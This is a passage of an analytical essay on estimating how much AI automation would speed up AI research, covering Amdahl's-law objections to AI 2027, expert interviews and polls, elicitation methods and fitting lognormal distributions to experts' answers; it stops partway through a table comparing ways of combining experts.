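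He doubts that AI will help so evenly. Besides running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Fields such as law and business planning may each need their own experts to judge a model's answers. If nobody finds a good way to grade AI's work on a subjective task, faster coding won't improve AI much at that task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection, that research can't go more than 10 times as fast if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time. They ask readers to imagine an AI that is far better than humans at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law alone would allow a speedup of at most 2. But if each experiment is three times as valuable, research goes 3 times as fast even if nobody saves any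 time. If AI also makes the other half of the work instant, research goes 6 times as fast. In general, if experiments become Q times as valuable and AI makes a fraction f of the work instant, the speedup is Q / (1 − f).

They are right that Amdahl's law sets no absolute limit on research, because it limits only how fast people can finish a fixed list of tasks, and better judgement changes the list. Newman replies that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but AI research consists of many different activities, and better experiments can't make up for every one that lags. He also expects the skill of choosing experiments to arrive well after the skill of running them. If so, better choices of experiments do little to support the estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder, which depends mainly on using chips more efficiently.

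The later multipliers require enormous gains from choosing better experiments. Even if experiments became 20 times as valuable, a 2,000-fold speedup would still require AI to eliminate 99% of the time the work takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments, because they see no sharp levelling off among top researchers, but this extrapolates very far from differences between people.

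### What Newman withdrew

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman explains that he had taken a superhuman AI researcher to be an AI that does what people with that job title do. Greenblatt pointed out that it has to beat humans at whatever task would otherwise hold up the research, so an AI with a serious gap in its abilities doesn't qualify. Newman therefore withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reaches each milestone, and said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

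This moves the difficulty from the speedup to the base time. If one research skill is very hard to teach an AI, a forecaster can account for that by using a longer base time before the milestone or a lower speedup after the milestone. Making both adjustments for the same skill puts the forecast date too late, and making neither puts it too early.

Amdahl's law still matters between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the speedup rise smoothly from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25 at the superhuman AI researcher, so a base time of four years takes about four months. But an AI that has every research skill except one might keep the speedup near 5 until it learns the last one, and the same four years would then take almost ten months. AI Futures Project's lower estimates of how much early AI systems help are a similar correction at an earlier stage.

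Newman still finds the highest multipliers hard to believe, though he admits his intuition may be wrong. His main remaining doubt is whether they are possible when supplies of computing power, real-world data and human experts are nearly fixed. One commenter argued that better research taste and flawless execution could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. In the commenter's view, a typical AI company employee is probably 10 times worse than the best one at using computing power, and a superhuman AI could be two such steps above the best employee.

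In another response, a commenter asks readers to imagine a company with OpenAI's computing power but only 300 mediocre researchers who work 100 times slower. The commenter argues that this company would surely make much less progress, so one with far more, far better and far faster researchers should make much more. The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't necessarily follow. If σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power matter equally today, cutting labour to a hundredth makes progress about 50 times slower, while multiplying it by 100 doesn't quite double the pace. The commenter doubts that the two effects differ so much, and no company has yet had enough AI labour to settle the matter.

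Newman would like someone to publish a full list of the activities involved in making a new model. Lifland tried to break the work down while developing the scenario, but felt thinking at a higher level was a better use of his time. A list would probably help with speedups between 2 and 10, where f is between 50% and 90% and small omissions matter little. For a speedup of 1,000 from automation alone, an overlooked task that takes 0.1% of the time would be enough to halve the speedup.

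## Asking experts how large the speedup will be

No company has replaced all its researchers with AI, so nobody has measured how much this would speed up research. Forecasters instead ask experts to estimate the speedup, and the kind of question they ask determines how they can use the answers.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | How much faster would AI progress be if every researcher had 30 fast AI copies? | One value, with no sign of how unsure the expert is |
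| Estimates of the parts | How much would bug-free experiments help? How much would better-chosen ones help? | Several factors, which someone has to combine |
| Reverse question | How much slower would your research go with a tenth of the computing power? | How far research depends on computing power |
| Quantiles | What speedup has a 10% chance of being too high? What about 50% and 90%? | Several points on a distribution |
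| Threshold | What is the chance that progress becomes three times as fast before 2029? | One point on a distribution |

An expert who estimates a speedup of 5 may mean anything from "4 to 6" to "1 to 50". Asking for quantiles removes that ambiguity. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In the spring 2026 results, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. The gap between the last two dates is 15 years and the gap between the first two is 11, a difference that a single guess of 2050 would not show.

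Those quantiles are for a date. The best-known expert estimates of the speedup itself come from simpler questions.

### The March 2024 interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports the results of March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviews took place before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so they record what a few researchers thought at that time.

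The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that their company suddenly had 30 AI copies of every employee. Each copy would be as capable as the original and work 30 times as fast. The compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional computing power to run the copies.

The researchers first thought of a real project that had taken them at least a month, and estimated how long it would take in this scenario. The interviewers asked what would stop the project from going even faster and whether the AI workers could get around each obstacle. They asked about AI progress as a whole only after this, in terms of time compression, meaning how long it would take to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress.

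| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20, while Kokotajlo and Lifland give about 1.5 to 20. The 1.5 figure matches Researcher 1's answer for three years of progress, so the ranges probably differ because of how that answer was counted.

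Kokotajlo and Lifland report a log-mean of about 5, which is the average of the answers' logarithms converted back to an ordinary number. This matches the log-mean of the five answers for the shortest period each researcher considered. Those answers have an ordinary average of 7.6 and a median of 3.3, so the central estimate depends on how a forecaster calculates it.

The answers also depend on how much progress the question covers. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup for the first three years of progress but only about a threefold speedup for ten years' worth. Researcher 5 expected the speedup to be larger for the longer stretch.

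There are reasons for both patterns. If AI compresses ten normal years of progress into three, researchers get only three years of growth in computing power instead of ten. One interviewee expected diminishing returns for a similar reason, once researchers had used up the readily available advances. Another expected a breakthrough comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant AI labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work. A forecaster who wants a speedup for a four-year base time should therefore ask about four years of progress.

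### When the parts don't match the whole

Later in the interviews, the researchers estimated how much they would gain from particular improvements, such as experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments where possible, and better allocation of staff and computing power. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each researcher's answers together, the log-mean was 14, almost three times the direct estimate. The gap didn't surprise them, given how uncertain the researchers were and how little time they had to think.

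The published answers suggest another explanation. Most of the estimates for the parts describe how much faster a project's experiments would run, so Amdahl's law applies. If experiments take half of the time, running them 14 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast. Multiplying these estimates to get an overall speedup treats experiments as all of the research.

The other explanation is that one person has a large effect on the result. Researcher 3 expected a factor of 2 to 5 from eliminating bugs, 2 to 4 from better design, 10 from smaller experiments and 10 to 100 from better allocation. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of between 400 and 20,000, but the researcher's direct estimate was 20. Researcher 5's estimates for the parts multiply to about 1.5, well below their direct estimates of 3 to 10, so asking about the parts doesn't always produce a higher number.

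Asking experts shows where they disagree. Researcher 3 thought better allocation could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, Researcher 5 put the gain at 5%, and Researcher 4 thought allocation didn't matter very much. They also disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One interviewee thought good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case choosing better would help a lot. Two people with the same overall estimate could hold opposite views on these questions.

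The interview script had no step where the researchers reconsidered their overall estimates after thinking about the parts. It would have been useful to tell Researcher 3 that the parts implied at least 400 and ask which number was wrong. Without that step, a forecaster has to choose between two inconsistent sets of answers. The overall estimates are the safer choice here because they at least refer to the right quantity.

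### Polls on computing power and talent

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used polls, which they describe as informal and unscientific. In one Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much computing power. About a quarter expected to work less than 1.2 times as fast as before, and more than a third expected to work over twice as fast. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, probably nearer to 2.

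A group of AI safety researchers on Slack answered the same question and its reverse. For ten times the computing power, their median estimate was 1.18 times the current speed. For a tenth of the current computing power, it was 0.6 times, with answers ranging from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the sample size as six, but for the reverse question they counted one person twice because that person gave separate answers for theoretical and empirical work.

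The reverse question is useful because researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Someone who has had to share a small cluster knows roughly what a shortage of computing power is like, but nobody has worked alongside 900 times as much labour.

A forecaster can't work out how much speed researchers would lose with less computing power from how much they would gain with more. The Slack group expected to keep 60% of its speed with a tenth of the computing power, but it would keep 85% if the loss mirrored the gain. The lower figure is reasonable if researchers run their most valuable experiments first, because losing those would slow research more than adding extra ones would speed it up.

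The people who answered may also need less computing power than researchers at leading companies, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. This contributed to their estimate that 30-fold speed would have a sevenfold effect. The adjustment is in the right direction, but its size is a guess.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, they also surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median researcher. The median answer was a factor of 6.25. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median was 3.25.

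Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the first question before they saw the answers. Recording a guess in advance is good practice because it lets readers see how much the survey changed the forecasters' minds. But the eight friends who responded were imagining two companies that have never existed. Much of the later part of the AI 2027 forecast depends on their opinions, because the multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher relies on the 3.25.

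### A threefold acceleration before 2029

The most carefully defined question about faster AI progress comes from a pilot survey that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. METR published the results in August 2025.

The survey measured progress in effective compute. To compare an older model with a newer one, METR asks how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the algorithms available when the older one was made. METR assumes the team has about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

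No single benchmark suits two very different models, so it is hard to tell when they perform equally well. The survey therefore relied on a hypothetical panel of experts, who would judge the models' relative economic value using benchmarks and other tests.

Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Suppose it grew tenfold a year during those six years, or a millionfold in total. To meet the threshold, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. A "threefold" speedup therefore means fitting three years of progress into one.

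| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The groups' forecasts are much closer together under this condition. METR concludes that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration. The superforecasters account for nearly all of the change. The experts may have already expected AI to reach that level, or thought that other obstacles would matter more.

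Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought they would learn much from AI beating humans at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027. Both groups would find it more persuasive if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

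The survey also asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities if AI progress accelerated threefold or even tenfold, but their forecasts remained far apart. According to METR, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on this.

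The threshold applies to total AI progress, so it corresponds to an AI 2027 multiplier of about 5 if computing power grows as usual. The question counts acceleration from any cause, so a boom in chip building could push progress past the threshold even if AI gave researchers no help. But both groups thought faster growth in computing power was unlikely, and they expected the most acceleration from post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run.

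The probability also depends on when the speedup starts. If AI progress suddenly became ten times as fast in July 2028, the years 2027 and 2028 would together contain 6.5 years of normal progress, which is enough to pass. If the speedup started in October 2028, they would contain only 4.25. Someone could therefore expect a very large speedup and still give a low probability because they expect it to come too late.

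Later accounts of the pilot leave out some of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives both groups' original medians correctly but states that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in the scenario with month-long projects, which is true only of the superforecasters. Cunningham and colleagues list the "8–20% chance" among the best evidence that AI progress will accelerate. These figures are evidence that informed people take the possibility seriously, but both groups considered it unlikely. The two figures are also medians, so they don't show the range of individual opinion. METR warns that answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

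### One point on the curve

A probability of passing a threshold fixes one point of a distribution and leaves the rest open. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the acceleration will be at least threefold, and assume that the distribution is lognormal. Both of these distributions fit:

| Median | Chance of more than 3 | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |
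| 1.2 | 20% | 7.2 | about 1 in 40 |

The forecaster with the lower median gives an extreme acceleration about 60 times the probability that the other forecaster does. Someone using the pilot's results to forecast an arrival date would have to choose between such curves with no survey data to guide the choice.

Asking about a second threshold would determine which lognormal matches a forecaster's answers. If the same forecaster also gave a 2% chance of a tenfold acceleration, the only lognormal that fits both answers would have a median of 1.3. A third threshold would show whether a lognormal fits at all. An extra question takes each participant little time, so future surveys should include at least three thresholds.

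The Forecasting Research Institute returned to AI research in a LEAP survey from November and December 2025, which it designed around the idea that AI could improve itself. The highlights in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover programming benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The spring 2026 highlights cover dates and the length of tasks AI can complete. Neither set includes an estimate of how much AI will speed up research. The forecasts they do include are easier to check than a speedup estimate, but a forecaster would need another model to convert them into one.

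### What formal elicitation adds

Analysts in fields such as nuclear safety, medicine and conservation often need a probability distribution when they have little data. They have developed formal procedures, known as elicitation protocols, for getting one from experts. Three of the best known are SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), Cooke's classical model and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

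A SHELF facilitator usually asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the median, and IDEA also starts with the limits. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they name, an effect called anchoring. An expert who starts with a best guess of 5 may then choose limits of 3 and 8, but might have chosen 1.5 and 30 if asked for the limits first.

For the scenario with 900 times the labour, a facilitator could first ask what would have to be true for progress to be only 1.2 times as fast. The expert might say that nearly all useful experiments need huge training runs. The facilitator would then ask how the speedup could reach 50, and only then ask for the median. An expert who settles on a median of 4 can check it by asking whether they would be equally willing to bet on either side of 4 at even odds.

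The protocols differ in how they combine experts' views. In SHELF, the experts make private judgements, discuss them and agree on the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to the discussion. In IDEA, they make private estimates, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons and privately estimate again, and the facilitator averages the results. Private estimates reduce the influence of the most senior or most talkative person.

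Cooke's method relies on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. If an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 such questions, about 18 of them should contain the true answer. An expert whose intervals contain only 10 is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. The method also gives more weight to experts with narrower intervals, since someone could otherwise score well by making every interval very wide.

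The interviews and polls behind AI 2027 included few of these steps. The five interviewees gave single numbers or short ranges for overall progress and did not say how confident they were. Researcher 4 spoke of "very wide bars" on the estimates, but nobody asked how wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves chose the 90% interval of 1.25 to 20 that they attach to the interviews.

The pilot was closer to formal practice. The organisers gave participants a precise definition, collected their reasons, and compared their forecasts with their accuracy on general-knowledge probability questions. Those questions can identify people who are generally overconfident, but they are a poor test of who understands AI research. Cooke's method uses questions from the experts' own field for this reason.

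AI researchers have little time. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whereas a formal workshop can take days. But the most useful steps are quick. Anyone interviewing five researchers could ask each for a low and a high value before the best guess, show them how their component estimates multiply, and let them revise their answers.

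### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers have shown how much the form of a question affects the answers. The organisers asked some participants for the year by which a milestone would have, say, a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. Both questions are about the same distribution, so the answers should agree, but people who gave probabilities implied later dates than people who gave years.

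The description of the milestone had an even larger effect. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. The 50% date for machines being able to automate every occupation was 2116. If machines could do every task, they could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how researchers interpreted the two questions.

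The wording of a question could also affect experts' estimates of a speedup. A forecaster can ask for the chance that the speedup will exceed 3, or for the value that the speedup has a 20% chance of exceeding. A good test is to ask each question to half of the participants. If the first half give a 20% chance of exceeding 3 and the second half answer 8, the wording has affected the result, and the final distribution should be wide enough to include both answers.

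Percentages cause a simpler kind of confusion. A project that goes 50% faster has a speedup of 1.5, but one that takes 50% less time has a speedup of 2. With 90%, the two speedups are 1.9 and 10. The notes to the AI 2027 Twitter poll list "20-200% faster" and "more than twice as fast" as consecutive answers, which overlap because 200% faster means three times as fast. Asking how many weeks of normal work fit into one week avoids the problem.

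People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. In METR's (2026) survey on AI tool use, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast, but the median answers to questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that respondents often think in terms of speed whatever the question. A researcher asked about the pace of AI progress could similarly answer about the pace of their own coding.

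Long questions make such mistakes more likely. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal argues that respondents probably misunderstood a long, complicated LEAP question. It mixed their beliefs about AI progress with their beliefs about the panel's accuracy. The LEAP team reworded its report to match what it had asked, but maintained that the main findings held. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each level of progress and using separate questions to score the forecasters. That seems right for speedups too, since nobody will be able to observe the true factor directly.

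The order of the questions could have affected the estimates in the March 2024 interviews. The interviewees first discussed what would hold back a project, then estimated the overall speedup, and only afterwards went through a list of ways to use computing power more efficiently. Thinking about obstacles first may have lowered their estimates, but the interviewers also asked how AI labour could overcome each obstacle, so the effect may be small. Reversing the order for some interviewees would have shown whether it mattered.

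### Who answered

Five interviews are too few to give a precise average. Even if the shortest-period answers came from a random sample of researchers whose views follow a lognormal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the log-mean of all researchers' answers would run from about 1.4 to 18. Removing Researcher 3 lowers the sample's log-mean from 5 to 3.5.

The samples weren't random. The interviewers found the five researchers through their professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress over the next decade. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends. People who know one another may have learned their views from the same conversations, so eight similar answers can contain much less information than eight independent ones. The eight experts in the pilot also weren't typical of the field. All had some experience of forecasting AI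 trends, but only five had a graduate degree in a relevant area or research experience in machine learning.

Other interviews suggest that experts in a wider sample would disagree more. Epoch AI asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their predictions about automation differed greatly.

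Researchers at the leading companies know the work best, but Sarma and colleagues point out that company researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's growing contribution, and that much of the evidence on AI's role in research comes from their own reports. The companies own the internal records that could be used to check these claims. Outside forecasters have less reason to exaggerate, but they don't know as well how long experiments spend waiting for chips. A good panel would include both groups and report their answers separately, as the pilot did.

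The hardest problem is the lack of past cases. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can look back at hundreds of similar days, but no expert has ever predicted the effect of replacing a company's researchers with AI and then found out whether the prediction was right. So nobody knows whether experts' estimates of the speedup tend to be too high or too low.

Experts have a mixed record on other AI questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. But in the LEAP survey at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% on one version of the test.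 The median expert in the spring 2026 survey came closer but still looks too cautious, predicting that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Experts' past underestimates of AI benchmark scores are a reason to widen the distribution over research speedups, but not to shift its centre in either direction. A benchmark score and a research speedup are different quantities. An expert could underestimate how quickly AI learns to code and also overestimate how much faster coding helps research, in which case raising the speedup estimate would make the forecast worse.

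Testing experts on smaller speedups would partly solve this problem. Researchers could predict how much AI will speed up their company's work a year from now, and someone could then measure the actual speedup. Several rounds would provide the calibration questions that Cooke's method needs. These questions would help most with forecasting the next doubling of the speedup, since an expert who can predict a speedup of 2 may still have no idea whether 900 times the labour would produce a speedup of 5 or 50.

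## Turning expert answers into a distribution

An expert who answers quantile questions gives two or three numbers, but a simulation needs a full probability distribution. The forecaster has to choose its shape, which determines how much probability goes to values the expert wasn't asked about, including the extremes.

### Fitting a lognormal

One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher has a median of 24 and a 90% interval of 5 to 112. The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the spread of the logarithm is

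σ = ln(112 / 5) / 3.29 ≈ 0.95

For an 80% interval, the divisor is 2.56. The median and σ determine the rest of the curve. In this case there is a 6 or 7% chance of a speedup above 100, and the 99th percentile is about 216.

The median of a lognormal is the geometric midpoint of its 90% interval, so the three numbers can be checked against each other. Here the midpoint is √(5 × 112), or 23.7, which is close enough to 24. Another of their estimates has a median of 26 and a 90% interval of 8 to 139, whose midpoint is 33, so no lognormal matches all three numbers. One solution is to use a different σ on each side of the median, 0.72 below it and 1.02 above. This preserves the information that the true value could be above the median by a larger factor than it could be below it.

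### Speedups below 1

With a lower median, the same spread includes implausibly low speedups. A lognormal with a median of 5 and a σ of 0.95 has about 4% of its probability below 1, where AI slows research down. That might happen at a company for a while, but the company could always stop using the AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's curve for the five interviews, with a median of 5 and a 90% interval of 1.25 to 20, still has about 3% below 1.

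This 4% doesn't affect the median wait, but it matters a lot for the average. With a base time of ten years, the average wait is 3.1 years, and more than a fifth of that comes from the cases in which AI slows research.

Forecasters usually fix this by truncating the distribution, which means discarding speedups below 1 and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. This lowers the average wait to 2.5 years but raises the median speedup from the expert's 5 to 5.3. Counting every value below 1 as exactly 1 instead keeps the median at 5 and gives an average wait of 2.9 years.

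A neater option is to fit the lognormal to the speedup minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. AI Futures Project tracks this quantity in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By this measure, a rise in the speedup from 1.1 to 1.2 counts as a doubling. If the median speedup is 5 and the 95th percentile is 24, this method puts the 5th percentile at 1.7, whereas an ordinary lognormal puts it at about 1.04.

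These methods don't work for an expert who thinks there is a real chance of no speedup at all. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed said that experiments already have to wait for computing power, so abundant labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Someone with a stronger version of that view might give a 10% chance to a speedup of 1, and otherwise expect about 5, with a 90% interval of 2 to 12.5. A mixture is the natural way to represent this view. The simulation uses a speedup of 1 in 10% of its runs and draws from the lognormal in the rest.

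With a base time of ten years, adding the 10% chance of no speedup raises the median wait only from 2 years to about 2.2. The average wait rises from 2.3 years to 3.1, and one run in ten now takes the full ten years. A single lognormal can't reproduce this. If it is wide enough to have a speedup of 1 at its 10th percentile, its 90th percentile is about 21, while the expert's is only about 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a mixture of four cases for the base time between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance to no wait, 25% to a case with a median of 2 years, and 30% each to two harder cases with medians of about 5 years. They replace the last three cases with one lognormal, whose 90th percentile is 10 years. Combining the cases directly gives a 90th percentile of 12 or 13 years, so the lognormal gives slow outcomes too little probability.

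### AI 2027's three estimates

For the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods.

| Method | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply separate gains | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Chain of steps based on surveys | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Direct survey, adjusted | 24 | 5 to 112 |
| Their choice | 25 | none |

The first method starts from the superhuman coder's speedup of 5 and multiplies it by seven further factors. Three of these range from 1.5 to 3: setting priorities more flexibly, catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and running smaller experiments. More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Better research taste contributes a factor of 2 to 8 because there are so many AI researchers, and another 1.5 to 5 because each one is better. Shared blind spots multiply the result by 0.3 to 1.

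The second method starts with the speedup of 7 from making today's researchers 30 times faster and the factor of 3 from having 30 times as many. Next, it accounts for the gain from making everyone as good as the company's best researcher. In the survey of eight friends, this gain was estimated at 6.25 for a company of median researchers, but some researchers at real companies are already better than that. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assume that half of the gain remains and use 2.5, the square root of 6.25. Finally, they roughly halve the result because copies of one AI are less diverse than a human team, an adjustment they call a wild guess.

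The third method takes the interviewees' average of 5 and doubles it, because the interviews were about all AI progress and software accounts for about half of that. It then multiplies the result by the same 2.5 for the quality of the researchers.

Doubling the experts' answers is a good approximation for large speedups but a bad one for small ones. The interview scenario let computing power keep growing, so a total speedup of T requires a software speedup of 2T − 1. An answer of 5 should become 9, and doubling gives 10, which is close. But an answer of 1, meaning no speedup, should stay at 1, and doubling gives 2. The method therefore cuts off the pessimistic end of the distribution by accident.

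Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted the second and third methods more than the first, and were surprised that the two agreed so well. I think this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and if the true factor is 1.25, the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval for it, both estimates fall to about 12 or 13. The intervals for the estimates are also so wide that it is mostly luck that the medians are within 10% of each other.

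They worked out these intervals but didn't use them. The simulation uses exactly 25 in every run, and they list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they had no time to model.

### Why multiplied factors come out too high

The 417 shows what can go wrong when a forecaster judges several gains separately and multiplies them.

The gains can overlap. Suppose bugs ruin half of all experiments. Catching the bugs beforehand would double the useful output of a company's chips, and so would stopping each ruined run the moment it starts. Doing both would still only double it, because both recover the same wasted half. In the calculation for the superhuman AI researcher, four of the seven factors are kinds of gain that the coder's speedup of 5 already includes. Kokotajlo and Lifland meant them as further improvements on top of the coder's. If the coder had already achieved those gains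 in full, the middle values of the remaining factors would give a speedup of about 30, close to the results of the other two methods.

The factors can also share a bottleneck. If 5% of the original research time is spent waiting, and none of the factors shortens that wait, a 417-fold speedup on everything else becomes a 19-fold speedup overall. Someone who considers one factor at a time can easily miss this, because the 5% hardly matters when research is going only twice as fast.

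Errors in the same direction compound when the factors are multiplied. If a forecaster is 20% too high on some of the seven factors and 20% too low on others, the mistakes mostly cancel. But a forecaster who is generally too optimistic about AI may be 20% too high on all seven, which makes the product 3.6 times what it should be.

Shared errors also make the interval too narrow. The superhuman coder's estimate of 5.8 comes from five ranges, and its 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 assumes they are independent lognormals. If the errors are instead perfectly correlated, the interval runs from the product of the five low ends to the product of the five high ends, or 1.9 to 18. The right interval is probably somewhere between these two.

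Multiplying separate gains doesn't always overstate the total speedup. Researcher 1 in the Forethought interviews expected gains of 30%, 15%, 5% and 20% from four sources. These multiply to a speedup of 1.9, well within that researcher's direct estimates of 1.5 to 3. Small gains leave little to double-count. The method works worst when there are many large factors, as in a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

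### Davidson and Houlden's range

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) collects several estimates of the software speedup in the scenario from the Forethought interviews, in which there are 30 fast AI copies of every researcher.

| Source of the estimate | Software speedup |
|---|---|
| Interviews, direct question | 10 |
| Interviews, separate gains multiplied | 28 |
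| Polls about having less computing power | 21 |
| Simple economic model | 15 |
| AI 2027, superhuman coder | 5 |
| AI 2027, superhuman AI researcher | 417 |

The first two values, 10 and 28, are the interview averages of 5 and 14, doubled to convert total progress into software progress. Any error in the 14 or in the doubling carries through to the 28.

The 21 is 7 × 3 from AI 2027's chain, before the adjustments for quality and diversity. Davidson and Houlden say the poll behind the 7 found that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would be 40% slower, which is 60% of normal speed. That was the raw result, but Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it to 40% of normal speed before calculating the 7. Using the raw result would give about 14 for that step and raise the estimate from 21 to about 42.

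The economic model gives more weight to researchers' speed than to their number. If researchers think 30 times as fast, progress is multiplied by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Both changes together multiply progress by about 15.

The last two rows are for different systems. Davidson and Houlden consider their system closer to the superhuman coder than to the superhuman AI researcher, which is as good as the best human researcher rather than the average one. They also mention a thought experiment about a company with fewer and slower researchers, which suggests a large speedup but doesn't yield a number.

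The first four estimates have a geometric mean of 17, but Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, lower than any of the four. They prefer a conservative figure because weaker AI systems may have made the easiest discoveries before full automation arrives. That reason is sensible, but a forecaster who combines the 8 with a base time that already allows for harder discoveries would count the same difficulty twice.

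Around this median they use a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32. Its three averages are quite different:

| Average | Calculation | Value | Wait for a ten-year base time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (32 − 2) / ln 16 | 10.8 | 0.9 years |
| Median | √(2 × 32) | 8 | 1.25 years |
| Harmonic mean | ln 16 / (1/2 − 1/32) | 5.9 | 1.7 years |

Dividing by the mean speedup instead of the harmonic mean makes the average wait look almost half as long as it is.

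The hard limits are more of a problem. Under this distribution, work that would take humans ten years is certain to take between about four months and five years, and nobody has evidence strong enough to justify that certainty. Researcher 3 in the interviews expected total progress to be 20 times as fast, which converts to a software speedup of 39, above the upper limit. Researcher 1's lowest answer, 1.5, converts to exactly 2, the lower limit. If that researcher was even slightly too optimistic, the true value has zero probability under this distribution.

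A lognormal with the same median and the same middle 90%, from 2.3 to 28, has about 3% of its probability below 2 and about 3% above 32. Using it hardly changes the typical result and avoids ruling out values that some of the experts consider likely. Davidson and Houlden say that this number is massively uncertain and that people can reasonably disagree about it, which is another reason to prefer a curve without fixed ends.

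### Combining several experts

So far each distribution has come from one set of numbers. With several experts, the forecaster also has to decide how to merge their distributions, and the usual methods can give very different tails.

Suppose two experts have lognormal beliefs. Expert A has a median of 3 and a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. Expert B has a median of 12 and a 90% interval of 3 to 48.

| Method | Median | 90% interval | Chance below 2 | Chance above 30 |
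|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 4.8 | 1.7 to 35 | 9% | 7% |
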